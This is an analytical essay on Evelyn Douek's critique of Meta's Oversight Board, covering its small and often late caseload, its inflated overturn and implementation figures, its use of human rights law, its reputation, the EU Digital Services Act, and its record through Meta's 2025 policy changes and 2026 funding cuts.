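Many people may want an independent appeal despite the low percentages. Some users may never have heard of the Board, and those who have can reasonably expect it to pass over their case. The Board had more than 20 members but issued 45 decisions in its first three years. The nine justices of the US Supreme Court issued full opinions in 60 cases in their 2021 term alone. Douek also cites the European Court of Human Rights, which has a roughly similar budget and reviewed about 36,000 cases in 2021. That comparison is looser, since a court can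 dispose of a case without writing a full judgment, and the Board's members work part-time. But they earn six-figure salaries, and their decisions are shorter than those of most appeal courts.

The decisions were also often late. Douek and Tia Sewell documented this on Lawfare in July 2022, and Douek found in the 2024 article that essentially every decision missed the deadline in the Board's own bylaws. In the footnotes of its transparency reports, the Board gave reasons such as leave and scheduling problems. Appointing more members might have helped, but in April 2023 the Board announced that the best number was 26, not the 40 originally planned, without explaining how it chose that figure.

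The Board's 70% rate of "overturning" Meta in its first year overstates how often the two disagreed. In many of these cases, Meta had already accepted that it was wrong by the time the Board ruled. When the Board shortlists a case, Meta reviews the post again, and in 2022 it concluded that its original decision was wrong in 32 of 50 shortlisted cases (64%). If the Board then rules on such a case, it still announces that it has overturned Meta. The Board's intervention is useful because the mistake would otherwise have stood. But Douek compares this work to an audit, because the Board is catching errors in how Meta applied its rules without necessarily changing the company's mind about what the rules should be.

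This weakens one argument in the Board's favour. In a 2023 assessment that Douek quotes, David Wong and Luciano Floridi call the Board's assertiveness a notable strength, citing its willingness to overrule Meta. The breast cancer and Navalny rulings support their view better than the overall rate at which the Board overruled Meta. In the breast cancer case, the Board insisted on its right to review a decision Meta had conceded was wrong, and in the Navalny case it rejected the rule Meta had applied.

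The label "Overturned" has become more misleading since June 2023, when the Board began issuing summary decisions, which deal only with cases where Meta has already reversed its original decision. The Board's online list of rulings, *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*, still marks many of these as "Overturned". Summary decisions have helped the Board decide more cases, as Meta had hoped. The case numbers for 2026 run to at least 40, although five belong to a single summary decision about slurs.

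### From implementation to benefit

Most of the Board's influence has to come through its recommendations, because each case decision directly affects very few posts. Neither Meta nor the Board had published figures on how widely Meta applied decisions to identical posts. By the end of 2023, the Board had made 251 recommendations and Meta had declined 50.

The recommendations varied greatly in importance. One was to translate the Community Standards into Punjabi, one of the world's most widely spoken languages. In another case, the Board discovered that Facebook had misplaced an internal policy for three years. Douek agrees that such discoveries are useful, but doubts that they should have required years of work and $280 million.

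Meta also classifies its own responses. When the Board asked it to "increase its investments in digital literacy programs", the company promised to continue rolling out existing ones and counted this as full implementation. At first it also counted things it was already doing as action in response to the Board. After Douek criticised this on Lawfare in February 2021, it created a separate category, "work Meta already does".

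That category still counts toward the headline figure. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) reports 317 recommendations, 74% of which were implemented, in progress or described by Meta as work it already did. In its later five-year report, the Board writes that Meta "has implemented 75%" of more than 300 recommendations. The two percentages are so close that the second probably includes all three groups. If so, it overstates how much Meta has implemented. Turner reports that Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025.

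Even a recommendation that Meta has fully carried out may not help anyone. The Board often asks for more detailed rules, fuller explanations or another chance to appeal, and assumes that these make moderation better. Douek wants it to test that assumption. In early 2023 the Board published some of its first data on the effects of its recommendations, which showed that Meta was sending more posts to human reviewers as a result. She replied that this is a benefit only if human review leads to better decisions.

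A newer example supports Douek. At the Board's suggestion, Meta began letting users add context when they appeal, for instance that a post was satire. According to the five-year report, more than 7 million people appealed against removals under the hate speech rules in February 2024, and 80% of them added context. But in 2023 Meta had said that when it let users add information, only 2% of what they provided was useful. The 80% figure shows that people want to explain themselves, but it doesn't measure how many of them got their posts back.

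Two other figures in the report come closer to what Douek asked for, because they measure what people could say. After the Board ruled that the Iranian protest slogan "marg bar Khamenei" was political rhetoric in that context and not a threat, Instagram posts containing it rose by 29% across the same pages, groups and accounts. After Meta relaxed its treatment of the Arabic word "shaheed", loosely "martyr", the number of daily posts that used the word and had more than 50,000 views rose by 19.5%. Both are before-and-after comparisons, so events in Iran or elsewhere may account for part of the increases.

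Whether such increases are good depends on the Board's purpose, which Douek complains the Board has never stated. Noah Feldman had wanted it to be a counterweight to censorship. By that measure the first term looks successful, since the Board restored a removed post in all but three of the cases where it overturned Meta. Someone who thinks Meta leaves up too much harmful material would consider the same record a failure.

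### Human rights law for a company

In every case the Board uses the three-part test it applied to Trump's suspension: legality (a clear and accessible rule), a legitimate aim, and necessity and proportionality. The test comes from Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

Douek accepts human rights law as a starting point, but she argues that rules made to restrain governments cannot simply be applied to a company, and that the Board rarely explains how they should change. Meta can't imprison people for what they say, although losing an account may take away someone's livelihood. People can leave a platform more easily than a country. Governments may want to silence opinions they dislike, while the main worry about a company is usually that commercial interests will distort its decisions. Meta also has more precise tools than a state and some right to decide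 what kind of service it offers.

The Board recognised the problem in January 2021, when it described clarifying the company's human rights obligations as its "principal task". It justified using the test by citing a UN special rapporteur, whose reports are persuasive but not binding, and Meta's voluntary commitment to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Those principles distinguish a state's duty to protect rights from a company's responsibility to respect them. In later decisions the Board mostly justified using the test by noting that it had always done so.

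Douek had warned about this in a 2021 article, *The Limits of International Law in Content Moderation*. She argued that human rights law leaves most hard moderation questions open, which gives whoever applies it a lot of discretion. If the Board does not explain how it uses that discretion, the legal language makes its choices look more settled than they are.

Three cases about warning screens, which cover a disturbing image until the user clicks through, illustrate the problem:

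- In June 2022 the Board considered a graphic video of a wounded body in Sudan. It approved Meta's warning screen, which it said put no "undue burden" on people who wanted to watch and protected the victim's dignity.
- Five months later, in the Russian Poem case, a post compared the Russian army in Ukraine to the Nazis and included a photograph of what seemed to be a dead body lying face down in a street. This time the Board rejected the screen as an unnecessary limit on expression, because the photograph had no "clear visual indicators of violence". It listed the Sudan decision among its sources but did not discuss it.
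- In June 2023 the Board approved a screen over a video that appeared to document war crimes against Armenian prisoners of war. It relied on the Sudan decision and acknowledged the Russian Poem case, but said little about the difference except that the earlier image was less graphic.

Douek accepts that these results can be reconciled. A warning screen may be justified for visible gore but excessive for a body without obvious wounds. But the Board did not say how graphic an image must be to justify a screen, or why necessity, a test designed for state restrictions, should stop a company from warning people before they see an apparent murder victim. No human rights court had ruled on warning screens in social media feeds, so the Board had to make that argument itself. Without it, moderators have little guidance for judging a new photograph.

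In another case, in April 2021, the Board upheld Facebook's removal of a post showing Zwarte Piet, a traditional Dutch figure often portrayed in blackface. It said human rights law would not allow a state to ban blackface generally, but a majority thought evidence of harm to Black people justified a stricter rule on Facebook. Harm alone cannot explain the difference, since a state could point to the same evidence. The majority might have argued that deleting a post is a much lighter penalty than a criminal conviction, or that a company may choose to offer a more welcoming service. It did not say which features of a private company mattered, so nobody could tell when else Facebook could restrict speech that a state could not.

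Laurence Helfer and Molly Land are more hopeful in *The Meta Oversight Board's Human Rights Future*. They compare the Board to international human rights courts, which also depend on the consent and support of those they judge and receive far more complaints than they can handle. Helfer and Land therefore see many of the Board's weaknesses as normal for such a body, and think it can still be an important check on Meta. They also think it is well placed to work out, case by case, how human rights rules for states apply to social media companies.

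Douek agrees about the opportunity, and the disagreement is mainly over whether the Board was using it. Her evidence on that question is strong. A young institution could be excused for leaving gaps as it developed, but only if its later decisions filled them. Douek found that the Board was commenting less often on the difference between states and companies. It also published little about its internal disagreements, which might have shown what the difficulties were. Only 14 of 39 cases recorded a minority view, usually in a sentence or two and never with names. Helfer and Land recommend letting members write separate opinions, which would address part of Douek's complaint.

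## Why did the Board win respect, and does that show it works?

The Board started with little claim to public respect, and early critics called it a "folly" and "toothless". Douek describes how, by 2024, reporters were covering its rulings much as they cover court rulings. The legal databases Westlaw and Lexis+ carry its decisions, and a leading casebook on internet law includes the Trump ruling. Israel's Supreme Court has cited the Board as an example of the due process Meta offers its users. London's Metropolitan Police and members of the US Congress have sent it comments on cases.

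In Part IV of her 2024 article, Douek asks how the Board came to be so well regarded when it left so much of its job undone. She thinks the Board's position between Meta and the public explains both.

### A servant of two masters

Meta already consults outside experts and affected groups, so it does not need the Board's advice. The Board adds public criticism. Douek argues that in return for its $280 million, Meta wants its rules to look more legitimate and wants to lose less money and goodwill over unpopular decisions. She expects Meta to obey the Board as long as those benefits outweigh the disadvantages of obeying.

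The Board's only protection is the embarrassment Meta would suffer by ignoring it, and that depends on how highly the public thinks of the Board. The Board loses public support if it never challenges Meta, because it looks like a sham, but also if it demands more than Meta will accept, because Meta ignores it and it looks weak. Meta can then ignore it with less embarrassment the next time. One member, the chief executive of the free-expression group PEN America, described the worry in an NBC News interview that Douek quotes: "if we play too hardball, they may shut us out entirely."

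Martin Shapiro, a political scientist who studied courts, described the same dilemma for judges under authoritarian governments. A court loses legitimacy if it defies the regime and is ignored, but also if it never defies the regime. A court that gets the balance right adds to the regime's legitimacy, because it is part of the regime. Douek concludes that the Board's successes likewise bolster Meta.

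In *The Meta Oversight Board's Human Rights Future*, Helfer and Land argue that comparisons with domestic courts mislead because they assume a stable legal system with checks and enforcement powers. Shapiro's version largely escapes that objection, since it concerns courts that lack such support. A bigger problem for it is Douek's own observation, in a footnote, that Meta seemed to receive no less criticism than Twitter and YouTube for letting Trump return, although only Meta had put his suspension through a public review. If the Board's good reputation did not protect Meta even then, Meta may have been getting little benefit from funding it.

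In Douek's account, the Board is safest when it criticises Meta's procedures. Rebuking the company for poor consultation or a missing rule earns headlines about holding Meta to account, while placing little burden on Meta and taking no side in the underlying dispute. If the Board decides what the rule should be, it angers whoever loses and may give Meta a reason to refuse to comply.

Douek uses this to explain several of the faults she found in the Board's first term. Returning hard policy questions to Meta spared the Board a fight over them. A theory of how human rights law applies to a company would have been controversial, and the members could have defended it only from first principles, so it was easier to present their conclusions as what the law required. She thinks the same incentives may partly explain the small caseload, since fewer cases mean fewer chances of a confrontation or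 a mistake.

Douek grants that strategic avoidance can make sense for a young institution that needs time to build support, and that nobody can know whether a bolder Board would have gained as much influence. But she thinks the strategy gets riskier as the Board gets older. Meta has little reason to refer its hardest questions to a board that keeps sending them back. She also expected the Board's usual remedy, more procedure, to become less popular as platforms cut spending on moderation.

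### The pattern and the motive

Douek relies mostly on published rulings and reports. These show what the Board decided and what it left to Meta, but she infers the motive. The closest thing she has to direct evidence is the PEN America chief's remark, which is about how hard to press Meta in the Board's "initial stages". It does not show that members avoided questions because the public was divided over them.

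The theory is also hard to refute, because it can explain gentle decisions as the Board protecting its relationship with Meta and harsh ones as the Board courting the public. Douek says the political calculation may be unconscious, and she concedes in a footnote that she treats the members "somewhat as a monolith".

More ordinary causes would produce similar rulings. Members who work part-time may find it easier to point out a missing procedure than to write a general theory of corporate speech rules. Lawyers often prefer to decide no more than a case requires, which was the formalist explanation Douek considered in 2021. The members may also disagree on principles but still agree that Meta should have consulted more people. In an NPR interview, *Meta Oversight Board co-chair responds to company's decision to end fact-checking* (Kelly, 2025), Michael McConnell said that meetings were contentious,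 partly because Americans think about free speech so differently from people elsewhere.

Disagreement should lead to narrow rulings wherever the members are split, whether or not outsiders care about the case. Douek's theory predicts narrow rulings wherever a clear answer would anger Meta or a large part of the public. The Board published so little about its internal disagreements in the first term that nobody outside could check which pattern held. But her theory also explains the Board's heavy investment in publicity and its choice of flattering statistics, which disagreement and legal caution do not.

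### Respect as a measure of success

Douek concludes that sociological legitimacy, or public respect, is a poor measure of whether an institution works. She thinks people responded to the Board's resemblance to a court. The Board gave them somewhere to direct their outrage, made disputes look settled and let them watch someone reprimand Meta. It could do this without improving moderation. The respect also came mainly from what she calls "elite constituencies". She fears it makes people complacent about the need for other reforms.

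Douek calls the Board "meaningfully independent" and does not claim that it is a sham or that Meta has captured it. She also blames its audience for first dismissing the Board and then accepting it without asking for proof of results. She does not offer a standard of her own. She says there are no obviously correct criteria for good moderation, and that the Board was supposed to be a place for arguing about them.

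That concession leaves room for a more favourable view of legitimacy. Price and Price (2023), in *Building Legitimacy in the Absence of the State*, treat legitimacy as something that different publics confer on an institution. They argue that where states cannot or will not regulate speech, a platform still has to make decisions and win acceptance for them. They see the Board's worldwide consultations and eminent members as rituals that help win that acceptance, and compare its design to classical architecture, which makes a building look like a seat of government. Douek describes much of this too, but with more alarm. Price and Price also say that the Board adds legitimacy most directly when it brings about changes that a range of people find effective and useful. Someone would have to find out whether the changes were effective, which Douek complains the Board has not done.

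### Notice, reasons and appeals for everyone

Douek sees lawmakers imposing the same style of oversight on the whole industry. She had set out her objection in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (Douek, 2022), a Harvard Law Review article. She argues that regulators and scholars picture moderation as a kind of court system, in which moderators apply written rules to one post after another. They therefore assume that a platform becomes accountable by giving each user notice, reasons and an appeal. Douek calls the result "accountability theatre". She points to the number of decisions, and also to the many important choices made before a particular post exists, such as how software ranks posts or how a company works with governments and fact-checkers. She considers many of these choices among the most important in moderation and wants regulation to cover them.

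On *The Sunday Show* (Hendrix, 2022), a technology policy podcast, she gave the example of Facebook's ban on mask advertisements early in the pandemic. Strict enforcement also caught volunteers who were making masks, while looser enforcement might have let counterfeits through. Facebook had to decide which kind of mistake it preferred, and hearing more individual appeals would not settle that. Appeals also give a skewed view of where the mistakes are. According to one of the Board's quarterly reports, people appealed the removal of their own posts 20 times as often as they appealed to have someone else's post taken down. Douek saw no reason to think that Facebook was 20 times less accurate when it removed posts than when it left them up.

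The law that concerns her most is the European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024. Platforms must give reasons when they remove a post, accept appeals for six months and involve a person in deciding them. Users can then go to a certified outside body. Jahangir (2025), in *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute Settlements*, explains that these bodies hear disputes over suspended accounts and lost earnings as well as posts that a platform removed or left up. Laws in Texas and Florida also require notice, reasons and appeals, and India's government has appointed committees to hear users' complaints.

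Douek doubted that reviewing a Facebook post six months later was worth much, and said there was no evidence that the extra procedure would make decisions more accurate. Griffin (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a feminist perspective in *Procedural fetishism in the Digital Services Act*, arguing that experience with comparable systems suggests the Act's appeal rights may have little practical effect, especially for less privileged users.

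But besides creating appeals, the Act requires platforms to assess the systemic risks they pose to society. Eder (2024), in *Making Systemic Risk Assessments Work*, calls these assessments a core component of the law, although the Act only sketches how to carry them out. Douek acknowledged them on the podcast. They are close to the kind of regulation she wants, so her criticism applies to the Act's appeal rights, not to the whole law.

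Kate Klonick, a legal scholar who had interviewed platform employees about moderation, replied in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* (Klonick, 2023) that Douek was attacking a view scholars do not hold. Many of the works Douek cites, including Klonick's own, had already described moderation as a complex system. Klonick argues that individual decisions are part of any such system, and that treating procedural rights and systemic reform as alternatives could undo protections that advocates fought to win. She is also wary of Douek's proposal for a government agency to oversee the least visible parts of moderation.

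The Board's own record supports Klonick on the value of individual cases. The Colombian cartoon case began with a single post and exposed a fault in Meta's image banks. Douek allows for this in her article, where she treats individual errors as possible signs of a wider failure. But the Board found the fault because it chooses a few cases and looks for the systemic problems behind them. A body that must handle every dispute users bring may not have the time or mandate to do the same.

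*The Role of Quasi-Judicial Oversight in Global Tech Platform Governance* (Chu 2026), a student note in the Georgetown Law Technology Review, compares the two models. Chu prefers the EU's dispute bodies because they need outside certification, whereas the Board has many ties to Meta and offers most users no redress. Chu thinks the EU bodies should copy the Board's practice of publishing its reasoning, working with civil society and recommending wider changes. Chu also thinks they need a common framework for their decisions, which now draw on national law and each platform's policies.

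Certification does reduce dependence on a single company, the problem central to Douek's argument. But the Act does not let the dispute bodies impose a binding solution, while Meta has at least promised to follow the Board's case decisions. Chu also ranks the two models by their legitimacy, the measure Douek distrusts. The note devotes about nine pages to the quality of the models' procedures and less than one to the legitimacy that comes from results, although it recommends that the dispute bodies evaluate the real-world impact of their decisions.

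### Meta's changes of January 2025

Events after Douek's article tested her theory. On 7 January 2025, less than two weeks before Trump's second inauguration, Meta announced that it would replace its fact-checking programme in the United States with Community Notes, a system in which users write the corrections. It also loosened its hate speech rules. The new text, quoted in PinkNews' *Anti-trans posts can stay, Meta board rules* (2025), permits "allegations of mental illness or abnormality when based on gender or sexual orientation".

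Meta had not consulted the Board about the hate speech rules. "This actually came as a surprise to us," McConnell told Kelly. The Board's first public response was nonetheless friendly. Aswad, McConnell and colleagues, in *Oversight Board to Engage with Meta on its Fact-Checking Replacement*, welcomed the news about fact-checking and looked forward to understanding the details, which suggests they did not yet know them. In an update, the Board promised to review the wider changes. Three days later McConnell, speaking only for himself, said it looked as if Meta was "buckling to political pressure". Hetzner (2025), in *Meta’s oversight board blindsided by Mark Zuckerberg’s decision to relax hate speech restrictions*, remarked on the difference in tone.

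The friendly statement fits Douek's view that the Board is careful not to provoke Meta. But she had predicted that Meta would ignore the Board if it became too demanding, and here Meta bypassed it without any obvious provocation. The respect the Board had earned among lawyers, reporters and campaigners gave it little leverage, perhaps because Meta was now more worried about the incoming administration. Some of the Board's old critics felt vindicated. A spokesperson for a rival watchdog called on the members to resign because Meta had "sidelined, ignored, and marginalized" them, according to *What does Meta's Oversight Board even do?*, a Fast Company article that the campaign group The Citizens excerpted.

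The Board became more critical in April 2025, when it published its first rulings to address the changes. In *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* (Oversight Board, 2025), it objected that Meta had acted "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", and had not said whether it had examined the effects on human rights. It made 17 recommendations, including that Meta assess how the new hate speech rules might affect LGBTQ people, immigrants and poorer countries, and report its progress every six months. PinkNews reported that the Board also wanted harmful language taken out of the policy. Most of this is the procedural rebuke Douek would expect. As in the nudity cases, the Board mainly asked for an assessment, and it did not tell Meta to withdraw the new permissions.

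The Board was much less evasive about the posts themselves. It ruled on 11 cases that day, several of them about transgender people and immigration. A majority let Meta keep up two videos that misgendered identifiable transgender people, and two posts showing South Africa's apartheid-era flag. A majority also ordered Meta to remove two anti-migrant posts from Poland and Germany, and the members unanimously ordered the removal of three posts supporting the 2024 riots in Britain. Disagreement did not stop the members from deciding, and the divided rulings came with extensive minority opinions, so the Board was now publishing more of the internal debate that Douek had found missing.

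Meta told Reuters that it welcomed the rulings "that leave up or restore content" but did not comment on those that required removals, according to The Daily Wire's *Meta Oversight Board Fumes As Facebook Ends Censorship Initiatives*.

Juha Tuovinen suspects that the Board was moving towards Meta's position. In Verfassungsblog's *The Meta Oversight Board in the Trump Era* (2025), Tuovinen contrasts the flag and transgender rulings with the Zwarte Piet decision and another from 2021, in which the Board approved the removal of a post that used racial slurs to criticise other Black South Africans. In the earlier decisions the Board worried about the cumulative effect of harmful stereotypes, but in the recent ones it seemed to require a much closer link between a post and any harm. Tuovinen acknowledges that new members or case-by-case balancing could also explain the change. The anti-migrant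 rulings also cast doubt on the suspicion, because the Board ordered removals on a subject where Meta had just relaxed its rules. The Board says the January changes did not affect any of the outcomes.

### The Board's standing in 2026

The Board has continued to criticise Meta's procedures. In June 2026 it raised "due process concerns" about how the company bans accounts, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026). But it has also kept deciding divisive cases. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (Oversight Board, 2026), it ordered Meta to take down a deepfake of a local politician because the video contained hate speech against refugees.

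In October, the co-chairs issued the *Oversight Board Statement On Protecting Election Integrity On Meta Platforms* (2026). They criticised Meta for wrongly restricting the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. They also complained that Meta publicises how many advertisements it stores and how many accounts it removes, but has no public measure of whether its election work is effective. Douek had made nearly the same complaint about the Board's own statistics.

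It is unclear whether this criticism has harmed the Board. In April 2025 The Daily Wire quoted its co-chair Paolo Carozza as seeing "no reason to think that Meta is soured on the board". A year later there were reports that Meta had cut the Board's funding and might end it after 2028. Platformer also reported that Meta was referring fewer cases and policy questions to the Board, as Douek had warned it might. Platformer's sources described shifting priorities and budget pressures, at a time when Meta was automating more of its moderation and spending heavily on AI infrastructure. They did not blame the Board's rulings for being too timid or too harsh.

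Carozza announced the new funding in May 2026 and said that Meta had renewed its commitment to refer difficult cases and that the Board would share its lessons with developers of AI models. Meta's commitment may be less firm than it sounded. Engadget's *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet* reported, citing an unnamed source, that Meta had so far handed over only half of the reduced sum for 2028 while the two sides discussed the Board's future, including whether it should work for other companies.
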